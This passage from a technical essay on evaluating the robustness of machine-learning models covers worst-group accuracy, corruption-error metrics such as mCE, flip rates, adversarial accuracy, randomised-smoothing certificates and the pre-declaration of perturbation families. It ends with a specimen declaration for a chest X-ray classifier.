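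Subbaswamy and colleagues also let testers choose what stays fixed. For example, the ordering of blood tests can change while the mix of patients stays the same. In a real diagnostic problem, the worst subpopulation had a very different age distribution from the original when all the features could change, but not when only the test orders could. Li and colleagues dispute how this earlier method estimates the loss and say that its proof contains errors, but choosing what to hold fixed is useful with any estimator. Neither method can show how a model will behave in conditions missing from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn, for instance, against judging performance in intensive care from emergency-department records.

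### A few groups or many?

People who favour a short list of groups chosen by experts want results that developers can act on. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) argues that developers who cannot tell what a weak cluster contains will not know what new data to collect. A short list also leaves more examples in each group and makes it less likely that a group will score low by chance.

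The argument for using many groups is that experts overlook some. The chest X-ray data included an unusually rich set of attributes, yet the clusters still differed in ways that none of them explained. But a long list of groups can exaggerate how much is wrong with a model, because several groups with poor results may share one fault. In *HiBug2*, fixing one error slice also improved accuracy on slices that overlapped with it.

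Much of this disagreement depends on whether experts can anticipate the important failures. They often can when the worry is discrimination, or when a physical cause such as darkness is well understood. They are less likely to anticipate a shortcut like the chest drain. A sensible compromise is to calculate WGA over a short declared list and search more widely for other groups to add. The search results should be reported separately, because the testers picked those groups after seeing the errors.

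Groups are harder to choose when attributes are missing from the data. According to a review that Bissoto and colleagues cite, fewer than 4% of the medical AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration come with information on race or ethnicity, fewer than 19% on age groups, and fewer than 1% on socioeconomic factors. One reason is privacy, since patients may not want to share sensitive information such as their race or health.

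Clustering needs no attributes, but it is a poor substitute for them when the concern is a particular demographic group. In the 2025 study, Bissoto and colleagues found that their chest X-ray clusters matched poorly with sex, age and ethnicity. A model could therefore perform badly on one ethnic group without this appearing in any cluster's results. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that their method, Domino, could give developers a false sense of security, and that biases in the embeddings may affect which groups it finds.

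It is often better to collect the sensitive attribute for the test set only. Calculating WGA does not require it for the training data, so a few thousand people who agree to share it may be enough. If even that is impossible, the testers should list the group as unmeasured, because readers may assume that the model passed if the group is left out.

### Criteria for a defensible list

The first criterion for choosing a group is its relevance to harm. For a model that reads road signs, pictures taken at night should be a group, because misreading signs at night can cause a crash. Pictures taken on a particular day of the week probably should not be, even if accuracy happens to be lowest on Tuesdays. For medical models, the choice of score also depends on harm, because a missed disease and a false alarm harm patients differently.

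A group's share of the data should also be able to change. Night pictures become more common in winter, and a hospital's mix of patients changes when it opens a new clinic. If a group's share is fixed and known, fairness is the only remaining reason to single it out.

Each group needs enough examples to give a reliable estimate of its accuracy. In the split version of the road-sign test, the unlit roads have only 80 pictures. If unlit roads matter, the testers should photograph more of them. Merging them back into a larger group would give a more stable estimate but hide the failure the testers were worried about.

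Finally, the testers should fix the list before they see the model's results. They need to write down where dusk ends and night begins, who will label unclear cases, which score they will use, how many examples a group must have and what happens to a group with fewer. Otherwise, a developer who sees a bad score for night could decide that the group is too small to count, merge it with dusk and report 80% instead of 40%.

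## How is degradation under a perturbation calculated?

Testers run the model on every perturbation at every severity, then reduce the many resulting scores to a few numbers. The formula they use can determine which of two models looks more robust.

### Mean corruption error

The 15 corruptions and five severities of ImageNet-C give 75 altered versions of each validation photograph in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Some corruptions vary from image to image, so every photograph in the fog set has its own pattern of fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich calculate a network's score in four steps:

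1. Measure the network's error rate on each of the 75 altered sets.
2. For each corruption, add up the error rates at the five severities.
3. Divide that sum by the same sum for AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. The result is the network's corruption error (CE) for that corruption.
4. Average the 15 corruption errors to get the mean corruption error (mCE).

If E(s, c) is the network's error rate under corruption c at severity s, and A(s, c) is AlexNet's, then:

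CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] ÷ [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)]

mCE = the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions

Researchers usually write both as percentages, so AlexNet scores 100. Lower scores are better. Under fog, for example, AlexNet's average error is 81.9% and ResNet-50's CE is 66, so ResNet-50's average error is about 0.66 × 81.9% = 54%.

Dividing by AlexNet's error rate adjusts for the difficulty of each corruption. AlexNet misclassifies 92.3% of images with impulse noise (random coloured specks) but only 56.5% of images with altered brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline will do, even an imaginary network that is always wrong, which would turn mCE into the ordinary average error rate. But the baseline affects how much each corruption counts. With AlexNet, an extra point of error under brightness raises mCE 1.6 times as much as an extra point under impulse noise.

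### Relative mCE

A network can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on any image, clean or corrupted. To separate the effect of the corruptions from general accuracy, Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculate a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error first:

relative CE(c) = [average error under c − clean error] ÷ [AlexNet's average error under c − AlexNet's clean error]

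Relative mCE is the average over the 15 corruptions. The two scores can move in opposite directions:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE improved by 23 points while relative mCE became slightly worse. AlexNet's error averages 78.9% over the 15 corruptions, 35 points above its error on clean images. ResNet-50's works out at about 61%, which is about 37 points above its clean error. ResNet-50 makes far fewer mistakes on corrupted images only because its clean error is lower. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that years of better architectures had hardly changed robustness itself.

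The accuracy ratio, by contrast, shows a large improvement in robustness. AlexNet keeps 0.37 of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 keeps 0.51. Subtraction penalizes accurate networks more because their accuracy can fall further. AlexNet's can fall by at most 56.5 points, while ResNet-50's can fall by 76.1.

Relative mCE also gives more weight to corruptions that affect AlexNet little, because it divides by the increase in AlexNet's error. Brightness raises that error by 13.0 points and impulse noise by 48.8, so an extra point of error under brightness counts almost four times as much as one under impulse noise. ResNet-50 has its worst relative scores under elastic distortion (146) and JPEG compression (132), which also affect AlexNet little. Without these two corruptions, its relative mCE would be 99.8. It is therefore safer to conclude that robustness by this measure hardly changed from AlexNet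 to ResNet-50 than that it declined.

Later networks improved on both scores. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, tested networks that Facebook had trained on about a billion Instagram images and then on ImageNet. The largest had an mCE of 45.7 and a relative mCE of 61.8.

### One pair of models, several verdicts

Suppose two models sort pictures into two equally common classes. A declared blur lowers model P's accuracy from 95% to 80% and model Q's from 75% to 65%.

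| | P | Q | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 75% | P |
| Perturbed accuracy | 80% | 65% | P |
| Absolute drop | 15 points | 10 points | Q |
| Accuracy ratio | 0.84 | 0.87 | Q |
| Growth in error (perturbed error ÷ clean error) | 4.0 | 1.4 | Q |
| Accuracy ratio, corrected for guessing | 0.67 | 0.60 | P |

The last row uses only the accuracy that a model has above the level of guessing:

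corrected ratio = (perturbed accuracy − chance) ÷ (clean accuracy − chance)

With two equally common classes, guessing gives 50% accuracy. P starts 45 points above that and loses 15 of them, or a third. Q starts 25 points above it and loses 10, or 40%. The ordinary ratio makes Q look better because it counts the 50% that Q could get by guessing as accuracy that survived the blur.

Correcting for chance makes almost no difference on ImageNet, where guessing among 1,000 classes gives 0.1% accuracy. The correction is also unreliable for weak models. A model that falls from 51% to 50% on a two-class test has lost all of its accuracy above chance, even though it fell by only one percentage point. If the classes are unequal in size, testers need to state what they count as guessing, because always choosing the more common class could score 90%.

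Of the formulas, growth in error penalizes accurate models most. A fall in accuracy from 99% to 97% triples the error rate, while a fall from 60% to 40% multiplies it by only 1.5. Growth in error is a poor way to choose a model, but it may be useful to an operator if a person has to fix every error, since the workload triples in the first case and grows by half in the second.

Someone choosing between P and Q should take P, which is more accurate with and without blur. The drop in accuracy is more useful for deciding what to fix. A better camera that removed the blur would raise P's accuracy by 15 points and Q's by 10.

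Benchmarks still rank models by the drop in score. In *REOBench*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested models that interpret satellite and aerial images, using 12 corruptions at five severities, and defined robustness as a small absolute drop. In one task, a model divides an image into regions, and the score measures how well these overlap with the true regions. The smaller version of GeoRSCLIP had the smallest drop, from 51.4% to 46.3%, and they describe it as the most robust. ScaleMAE dropped further, from 68.9% to 60.0%, but scored higher than GeoRSCLIP under all 12 corruptions, so few users, if any, should prefer GeoRSCLIP for this task.

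Testers should therefore report clean accuracy, perturbed accuracy and the chance level together. Readers can calculate every row of the table above from those three numbers. They cannot recover the two accuracies from a 10-point drop alone, which could be a fall from 95% to 85% or from 60% to 50%. Ideally, testers would also publish the accuracy for each perturbation family at each severity, so that readers can calculate their own averages.

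Composite scores make working backwards even harder. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, test models that answer questions about scientific images, and combine four quantities in one index:

- The relative loss of accuracy, which is 1 minus the accuracy ratio.
- The change in calibration, meaning how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.
- The loss of variety in the model's answers.
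- A weighted rate at which correct answers become wrong.

Rehman and Shafique tried several weightings and found that the resulting scores were highly correlated, so the exact weights probably matter little. A bigger problem is that some models do not output their confidence, which is needed for the calibration term. For these models, they average the other three quantities and argue that this neither helps nor harms a model. However, it can make a model look less robust. For example, if the calibration term is 0.05 and the other three quantities are 0.25, 0.10 and 0.20, the average is 0.15 with the calibration term and 0.18 without it.

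### Prediction flips

A flip is a change in the model's answer after a perturbation, whether or not the original answer was right. The number of flips can't be calculated from clean and perturbed accuracy alone, because answers that become right offset answers that become wrong. Q's accuracy fell by 10 points, which could mean that 10% of its answers changed, all from right to wrong, or that 60% changed, 35% from right to wrong and 25% from wrong to right. P's flip rate must be between 15% and 25%.

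Hendrycks and Dietterich measure flips with a companion dataset, ImageNet-P, in which each photograph becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames that gradually tilts, slides or changes in some other small way. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames on which the network's answer differs. When the picture gradually changed size, ResNet-18 gave a different answer on 15.6% of neighbouring frames. For noise, where the frames have no natural order, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each noisy frame with the clean picture.

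A network can be more accurate than another under corruption and still flip its predictions more often. ResNet-18 has a lower mCE than VGG-19 (84.7 against 88.9), but its flip rate averages 73% of AlexNet's, compared with 67% for VGG-19. A network that gave every picture the same label would never flip, so flip rate should be reported together with accuracy.

Flips are especially informative when average accuracy hardly changes. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from four benchmarks and gave them to 13 language models. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five points. They also compared the grade for each original question with the most common grade across all its wordings. For GPT-3.5, an older model, these two grades differed on 16.5% of questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark, although accuracy differed by only half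 a point. The possible grades were correct, incorrect and not attempted, so some of these differences were between incorrect and not attempted.

### Averages and worst cases

Testers also have to decide how to combine results from different perturbations. They can average the accuracies over all perturbation families, report the lowest family accuracy, or take the worst result for each input, so that an input counts as correct only if the model gets every altered version of it right.

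Imagine three models that each see 100 pictures under the same five perturbations, and that each give 400 right answers out of 500:

| Where the errors fall | Average | Worst family | Worst version of each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same 20 pictures every time | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| On a different 20 pictures under each perturbation | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| On all 100 pictures under fog, and nowhere else | 80% | 0% | 0% |

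If a model gets a picture right under every perturbation, it also gets it right under the worst one. The per-input score therefore cannot be higher than the worst-family score, which cannot be higher than the average.

The average suits a user who expects to meet all the perturbations about equally often. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average performance over corruptions, weighted roughly by how often each occurs in the real world, so a user in a foggy port would need to give fog more weight than ImageNet-C does, since it weights all corruptions equally.

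When nobody knows which perturbation will occur, accuracy under the worst perturbation family is more informative than the average. In the scene-recognition part of *REOBench*, the models SATLAS and VHM average 74.1% and 76.7% accuracy over the 12 corruptions. Motion blur is the worst corruption for both, and it reduces their accuracy to 32.4% and 59.7%. An operator whose camera shakes would find this 27-point difference more useful than the three-point difference between the averages.

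*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), which compares 30 language models, counts a model's worst result among the versions of each input. The perturbations are mild, such as common misspellings and changes in capitalisation. On tasks with graded scores instead of right or wrong answers, each input receives the lowest score among its versions. Scores can fall sharply. On NarrativeQA's questions about stories, the 530-billion-parameter model TNLG v2 fell from 72.6% to 38.9%.

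A drop measured this way is not comparable with a drop in average accuracy, because it can grow with the number of versions tested even when the model is equally good. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each version of a question correctly, and its errors are independent, it will get all five of five versions right 77% of the time and all 20 of 20 versions right 36% of the time. Per-input scores are therefore comparable only when the tests use the same versions, or at least the same number of them.

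The accuracy expected from guessing can also change under perturbation. On CivilComments, a toxic-comment dataset in HELM, guessing gives about 50%. On comments that mention Black people, the model OPT fell from 51.3% to 8.8%. A model that guessed separately on each of four versions of a comment would get all four right only 6% of the time. OPT had almost no accuracy above chance to lose, so the drop mainly shows that its answers changed with small changes in the text. A useless model that always gave the same answer would have stayed at 50%.

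Faulty perturbations also matter more in the per-input version. If 5% of paraphrases accidentally changed the meaning of the question, average accuracy would change little, but with five paraphrases per question, about 23% of questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues checked their paraphrases with two automatic filters and then with human annotators, who agreed with 92–98% of them, depending on the dataset. Because the filters discard some paraphrases, the number left can vary between questions, and a question with more versions is harder to get entirely right.

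Some researchers count only questions that the model being tested first answered correctly. On such questions, *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which trains a language model to write paraphrases that expose factual errors, reports the error rate on a single paraphrase and the share of questions on which at least one of five paraphrases produces an error. Larger models generally have lower error rates on a single paraphrase but still fail noticeably often on the worst of five.

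Both figures leave out questions that a model first got wrong and then got right. A model that guessed between two answers every time would have an error rate of 50% on a single paraphrase and 97% on the worst of five, even though its average accuracy had not changed. Reporting the recoveries as well as the losses would show this.

### Adversarial accuracy

Adversarial accuracy extends the per-input worst case from a short list of changes to a whole declared set of allowed changes, which the tester searches. The set is often a norm ball, which contains every image within a stated distance, ε, of the original. Under the L∞ norm, for instance, no pixel value may change by more than ε. True adversarial accuracy is the share of inputs for which the model is right on every image in the ball.

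Testers can't try every image in the ball, so they use search methods such as projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the model's loss, then takes a step that increases the loss. If the step moves the image outside the ball, PGD moves it back to the nearest allowed point. It repeats this a set number of times or until the model gives a wrong answer.

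If the search finds no harmful change in the ball, either none exists or the search missed one. The measured accuracy counts both cases as successes for the model, so it is equal to or higher than the true value, and a weak search can make a fragile model look robust.

Orhan shows how large this error can be. The networks below were tested on images altered by up to 6% of the largest pixel value. One attack used images that had fooled a different network, and the others used the tested network itself to search for images that would fool it.

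| | Clean accuracy | Images made for another network | 10-step search | 50-step search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Instagram-trained network | 85.4% | 82.6% | 29.7% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained network | 65.3% | not reported | 55.7% | 47.9% |

Stopping the search after 10 steps would have given the Instagram-trained network an adversarial accuracy of 30%, when the true figure was zero. The other network was trained on attacked images, and its accuracy fell much less with a longer search. Its 47.9% is still only an upper limit, because a better search might find more failures. An adversarial score should therefore come with the clean accuracy, the norm, the value of ε, the search method and the number of steps.

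The Instagram-trained network also had the best average performance on ImageNet-C's common corruptions published at the time, but it failed on every image when someone searched for the worst small change.

### Certificates

A certificate proves that no change within some distance can alter the answer, so the result doesn't depend on the search. Randomised smoothing, a widely used certification method, builds a new classifier from an existing network. The new classifier makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the label that the network gives most often.

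Let p be the probability that the network gives this top label to a noisy copy. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change smaller than:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and R is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. If testers also have an upper limit, q, on the probability of the second most common label, they can use a more general formula:

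R = (σ ÷ 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)]

The simpler formula comes from working out how quickly the top label could lose its majority. Changing the input by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. In the worst case, the region where the network gives the top label has a flat boundary, and the cloud moves perpendicular to it, out of the region. The probability of the top label then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d ÷ σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

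With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58 for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each by 0.0015 would produce a perturbation as large as the radius. A change of 0.0015 is less than half of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

Testers estimate p from a sample and use a cautious lower limit, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Increasing σ allows larger radii but makes the copies harder to recognise, which lowers p and the classifier's accuracy.

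Certified accuracy at a radius r is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with R at least as large as r. The label must be correct because a certificate can also guarantee that a wrong answer will not change. For the same classifier and the same ball, true adversarial accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under any attack. If certified accuracy is 40% and accuracy under the strongest attack tried is 55%, the model withstands that attack on 15% of inputs without a certificate, and it is unknown whether another attack would succeed on them.

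The guarantee covers every kind of change inside the radius, including ones that nobody declared, but common corruptions are usually far outside it. Fog that changed every pixel value by 0.1 would move the same image a distance of about 39, so a certificate with a radius of 0.58 gives no information about the model's accuracy in fog.

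## How should the perturbations be chosen and declared?

Saying that a model is robust to blur leaves out how strong the blur is, which score has to hold up and how much of it the model may lose. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, fill these gaps with a definition in four parts:

- The target is what has to stay stable, such as accuracy in use.
- The modifier is what changes, such as the sharpness of the pictures.
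- The domain is the range of changes that count, such as blur up to a stated width.
- The tolerance is how far the target may move.

The target is robust if no change within the domain moves it by more than the tolerance. With T for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain and α for the tolerance:

distance between T and T | do(M = m) ≤ α, for every m in D

The term do(M = m) means setting the modifier to m and changing nothing else. In the road-sign example, blur lowered model A's accuracy by 19.1 points and model B's by 9.4. B is therefore robust to that blur at a tolerance of 10 points but not at five, while A is not robust at either tolerance.

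The formula has to hold for every change in the domain, so a model fails if a single perturbation violates it, whereas benchmarks usually average over perturbations. The formula limits gains as well as losses because it measures the size of a change in performance and ignores its direction. A model that read blurred signs 12 points better than sharp ones would fail with a tolerance of 10 points. Testers usually care only about losses and can define the tolerance to limit only those.

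The right tolerance depends on how much harm an error can do. Freiesleben and Grote would set a lower tolerance for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

The choice of test also depends on the danger expected in the setting, as Tamponi and colleagues show by comparing two studies of networks that detect disease in medical images. The kidney cancer study tested for deliberate tampering, using six adversarial attacks at three strengths each. For tuberculosis, the concern was a change of population, so the testers trained the network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both studies compared AUC before and after the change, but neither measured robustness to the other danger. The American X-rays showed different patients, so the tuberculosis test was not a perturbation test, and a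 lower AUC could come from the patients, the equipment or the other lung abnormalities in the American data.

### Deriving the families from expected use

The obvious first step is to list what will differ between the test data and daily use. For a hospital scanner, Tamponi and colleagues mention the scanner model, the patient's size and the radiation dose. For text, they separate changes to characters, words and sentences, which correspond roughly to typing errors, word substitutions and differences in style.

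Testers can also draw families of perturbations from past failures. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that matched certified specialists at grading eye photographs during development but could not grade many taken in poorly lit Thai clinics. Anyone testing a similar model should include dim and uneven light. They also cite a pneumonia model that relied on hooks at the edges of X-rays, and warn that a model might rely on clinicians' handwritten notes. Testers can check for both shortcuts by masking the edges and the notes, which should not change the diagnosis.

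Perturbations cannot simulate some changes. A model trained on COVID-19 symptoms from 2020 would be applied to patients with different symptoms in 2022, because the virus had mutated. If a hospital uses a model to decide who gets treated first, some patients may go elsewhere, which changes the population the model is used on. Editing old records cannot show what the new ones will look like, so testers need new data for these cases.

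Tamponi and colleagues also let the type of model guide the choice of perturbations. This is sensible when a developer is looking for weaknesses in one model. A comparison, though, has to use the same perturbations for every model, or the result will partly reflect which model had the easier ones.

### Checking that the correct answer survives

A perturbation test normally reuses the original labels, so if a perturbation changes the correct answer, the test will count correct predictions as errors. Whether this happens depends on the task as well as the perturbation. For example, flipping a chest X-ray from left to right leaves the label "pneumonia" correct but makes a label naming the affected lung incorrect.

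Automatic paraphrases are a common source of such faults. In the rewording study by Faghih and colleagues, annotators disagreed with 2–8% of the paraphrases even after filtering, and unfiltered paraphrases are presumably worse. These rates are comparable to the typical change in average accuracy, which was no more than five points.

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 85% after paraphrasing, and 4% of the paraphrases change the correct answer. If the model answers all of those correctly, testers using the original answer key will mark them all wrong. The model would have got about 90% of them right in the original wording, so the faulty paraphrases account for about 3.6 of the 5 points lost. The error can also favour the model, because it gets credit for repeating the original correct answer when that answer is now wrong.

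The best remedy is for people to check a sample from each perturbation family at the highest severity before the test, without seeing any model's answers. Checking only the items that a model got wrong would remove the faults that hurt its score and keep the ones that helped.

Strong blur can erase a small collapsed lung from an X-ray. The label is still true, because the patient still has the condition, but nobody could read it from the image. A hospital may want to count these cases as failures, since the patient goes untreated either way. Someone comparing models learns little from them and should stop at the severity where people can no longer read the image. Models can also fail on images that people can still read. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) shows a detector missing objects in added snow that a person can see clearly, and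 cites earlier work in which networks lost accuracy much faster than people as images got worse.

### Setting the severity

Two perturbations can change the pixels by the same amount and look very different, so the amount of change is an unreliable measure of severity. It is usually measured by the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared change in pixel value. With pixel values from 0 to 1, adding 0.1 to every pixel makes a picture slightly brighter and gives an RMSE of 0.1. Changing 4% of the pixels by 0.5 can leave specks all over the picture, but the RMSE is still 0.1, because the average squared change is 0.04 × 0.5² = 0.01 and its square root is 0.1.

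Michaelis and colleagues tested whether a corruption's RMSE predicts how much it harms a network's performance. They applied the 15 corruption types from ImageNet-C to everyday photographs and ran Faster R-CNN, a network that finds and names the objects in a picture. On average, it kept 60% of its score on the uncorrupted photographs. The correlation between a corruption's RMSE and the share of the score kept was 0.45, so the network tended to do somewhat better under corruptions that changed the pixels more. They explain that fog and brightness alter the whole picture but preserve its local structure, whereas impulse noise alters few pixels but does great damage.

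They also tried structural similarity (SSIM), which estimates how alike two pictures look to a person. Its correlation with the share of the score kept was 0.48, this time in the expected direction, which would explain only about 23% of the variation. With 15 corruption types, correlations of this size could easily be due to chance. Neither measure predicts difficulty well enough to justify treating "severity 3" blur and "severity 3" fog as equally hard.

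Physical units are more useful, because an operator can compare them with conditions on site. Michaelis and colleagues used street scenes with three densities of simulated fog, given as the rate at which fog weakens light over distance:

| Attenuation per metre | Light arriving directly from 50 metres away | Share of clean score kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 78% | 83% |
| 0.01 | 61% | 69% |
| 0.02 | 37% | 51% |

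The middle column follows from the usual attenuation formula, e^(−rate × distance). A port that records its visibility could work out which row applies on a typical morning. A word such as "rainy" is much less informative. On a set of real driving scenes, the detector scored 27.8 in clear weather and 27.6 in rain, but Michaelis and colleagues note that many of the "rainy" pictures show only wet roads.

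Where records exist, testers can take the levels from them, for example the median, 90th percentile and 99th percentile of motion blur in last year's pictures. One level beyond the expected range is worth adding to find out where the model breaks down. Testers should not tune each perturbation family until it does the same damage to a reference model, because that would hide the differences between families, which are part of what the test is supposed to reveal.

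### Avoiding near-duplicate families

If a list contains four kinds of blur and one kind of fog, an equal average gives blur four times the weight. This matters most when the kinds of blur are so similar that a model that handles one handles them all. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measure the similarity by training on one corruption and testing on another:

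1. Train three identical networks, one on clean images, one with corruption 1 added to half of its images and one with corruption 2 added to half.
2. Calculate each network's accuracy ratio under both corruptions.
3. Divide the gain that training on corruption 1 brings under corruption 2 by the gain from training on corruption 2 itself.
4. Do the same with the corruptions swapped, and average the two results. If the average is negative, set it to zero.

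For example, suppose a network trained on clean images has a ratio of 0.50 under noise and 0.40 under blur. Training on noise raises these to 0.90 and 0.60, and training on blur raises them to 0.70 and 0.90. Under noise, blur training gains 0.20 and noise training gains 0.40, a fraction of 0.5. Under blur, noise training gains 0.20 and blur training gains 0.50, a fraction of 0.4. The overlap is the average of the two fractions, 0.45. It is 1 for identical corruptions and 0 for corruptions with nothing in common.

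Laugros and colleagues calculated the overlap for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using 100 classes of images. Two network designs gave very similar results. The three kinds of noise overlapped strongly, and in general so did the corruptions that damage fine texture. Laugros and colleagues then put the eight corruptions with the most overlap (three noises, four blurs and pixelation) in one group and the other seven in another, and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 alongside four networks known for doing well on ImageNet-C. The scores are corruption errors, so lower is better:

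| Network | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four networks improved more on the overlapping corruptions, and ANT improved by 21 points on those compared with five on the others. This imbalance can change how networks rank. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, ANT scores about 63.7 and AugMix about 65.5, which favors ANT because lower scores are better. If the eight overlapping corruptions counted as a single family, ANT would score 67.0 and AugMix 65.1, which favors AugMix. Counting them as one is extreme because they do not overlap completely, but giving each of the eight the same weight as each of the other seven is also hard to defend.

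The last two columns show corruptions missing from ImageNet-C. "Border" paints a frame of one shade around the picture, and "obstruction" covers a square somewhere inside it. Neither overlaps with any of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, and three of the four networks did worse than the ordinary one on both. The thickest frame covers about 64% of the picture, so some of these errors may be on objects that nobody could see. But this would affect all five networks, so it would not explain why three did worse than the ordinary one.

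Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it doesn't overlap with any already there. This seems too strict for a test of a particular product, because a car's camera will be subject to both motion blur and poor focus, and its operator will want results for both. Averaging scores within each cluster of similar corruptions, and then across clusters, lets the benchmark include both without giving them extra weight in the overall score.

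The method also requires training a separate network for every corruption, and the ImageNet-C calculation took two weeks on one graphics processor. The score can become erratic when the ordinary network already performs well under a corruption, because the gain in the denominator is then close to zero.

### Why the declaration comes first

Testers who choose perturbations after seeing the results can make almost any model look good. Suppose a model loses 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 points under ten perturbation families, for an average loss of 11 points. A developer who publishes only the five mildest results can report an average loss of 6 points without misreporting any number. Testers can also skew the average less deliberately, by dropping a family because its results "look wrong" and never questioning the families with good results.

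A written declaration also lets other people repeat the test if it gives enough detail, not just the names of the perturbations. For example, Michaelis and colleagues had to modify the ImageNet-C corruptions to work on pictures of any size, so "fog" refers to slightly different operations in the two benchmarks. They published their version as a software library. A declaration should identify the exact version of the code, its settings and the seeds, which are the starting numbers that determine its random choices.

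A declared list of perturbations can still be a poor one, because a developer who has already tested the model in private can declare only the perturbations it handles well. To guard against this, someone other than the developer can write the declaration, or the developer can deposit a dated copy before the final model exists. The declaration should also give a reason for each family of perturbations, so that readers can spot obvious omissions.

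### Publishing the list without giving the test away

The main objection to declaring perturbations is that developers can train on them, so a small drop in performance may not carry over to other conditions.

Michaelis and colleagues deal with this by asking developers not to train on any of the 15 test corruptions. They provide four others for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and a change of colour saturation. This separation is weaker than the different names suggest, because the three kinds of noise in the test overlap so strongly that tuning on speckle noise would probably help with all of them. Families kept for tuning should therefore have little overlap with those in the test.

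A rule against training on the test also depends on trusting developers to follow it. Testers can rely less on that trust if they publish the families of perturbation, such as fog, but keep secret the specific instances, such as the fog pattern on each picture. This prevents a model from memorising the test images, but a developer can still generate other fog and train on that, and has good reason to if the model's users drive in fog.

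Withholding whole families gives more protection, but outsiders cannot criticise the secret part of the list beforehand or check that it stayed the same. Testers can solve the second problem by publishing a cryptographic hash of the secret list, a short code calculated from the file that would change if anyone edited it. After the test, they release the file and choose new secret families for the next round.

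A model may degrade more on the secret families because its developer trained it on the public ones or because the secret ones are harder. Comparing it with a reference model trained on neither helps to separate these explanations. If the reference model loses 10 points on the public families and 14 on the secret ones, while the new model loses 4 and 13, the new model does better by 6 points on the public families but only 1 on the secret ones. Most of its improvement is then limited to perturbations that its developer could see.

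### A specimen declaration

The following declaration is for an invented classifier that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays so that a radiologist can read the urgent images first. The severities and limits are also invented. A real hospital would base them on its equipment records and its doctors' judgement of what delay is acceptable.

| Item | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Task | Flag collapsed lungs on chest X-rays of adults at one named hospital. |
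| Test data | All eligible images from one calendar year, none of them used in training. Two radiologists label each image, and a third settles disagreements. |
| Metric | Sensitivity, with specificity reported beside it. The decision threshold comes from separate validation data and stays fixed throughout. |
| Groups | Chest drain or no drain; beam from front to back or back to front; men and women; ages 18–40, 41–65 and over 65. A group with fewer than 100 collapsed lungs counts as unmeasured. |
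| Family 1: lower dose | Simulated noise at 75%, 50% and 25% of the normal radiation dose. |
| Family 2: movement | Motion blur of 0.5, 1 and 2 millimetres. |
| Family 3: contrast | Contrast lowered by 10%, 20% and 30%. |
| Family 4: position | Rotation by 3, 6 and 9 degrees, in a random direction. |
| Family 5: notes | All writing and markers masked, at one severity. |
| Label check | Before the test, two radiologists read 200 altered images with collapsed lungs from each family at its highest severity. If they miss more than 5% of the cases they saw on the originals, the testers lower that severity and repeat the check. |
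| Seeds and code | Seeds 1 to 5, with the same random patterns for every model. The declaration names the software version. |
| Combination rule | Average over seeds, then over severities within each family. Do not average over families. Publish every separate result. |
| Tolerance | In every family, sensitivity may fall by at most 3 points overall and 5 points in any measured group. Specificity may fall by at most 5 points overall. |
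| Training | The developer states which of the five families, if any, appeared in training. |
| Exclusions | Children, other hospitals, deliberate attacks and combinations of two families. Images that the software fails to process stay in the test and count as errors. |

The groups come from failures described earlier, such as missed collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain. The tolerance applies to each group separately.

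Suppose the classifier catches 92% of collapsed lungs on the original images, and 91%, 90% and 84% at the three reduced doses. The average at the reduced doses is 88.3%, a fall of 3.7 points, so the classifier fails. If the developer could choose the severities after seeing these results, they could leave out the lowest dose, which would raise the average to 90.5% and let the classifier pass.

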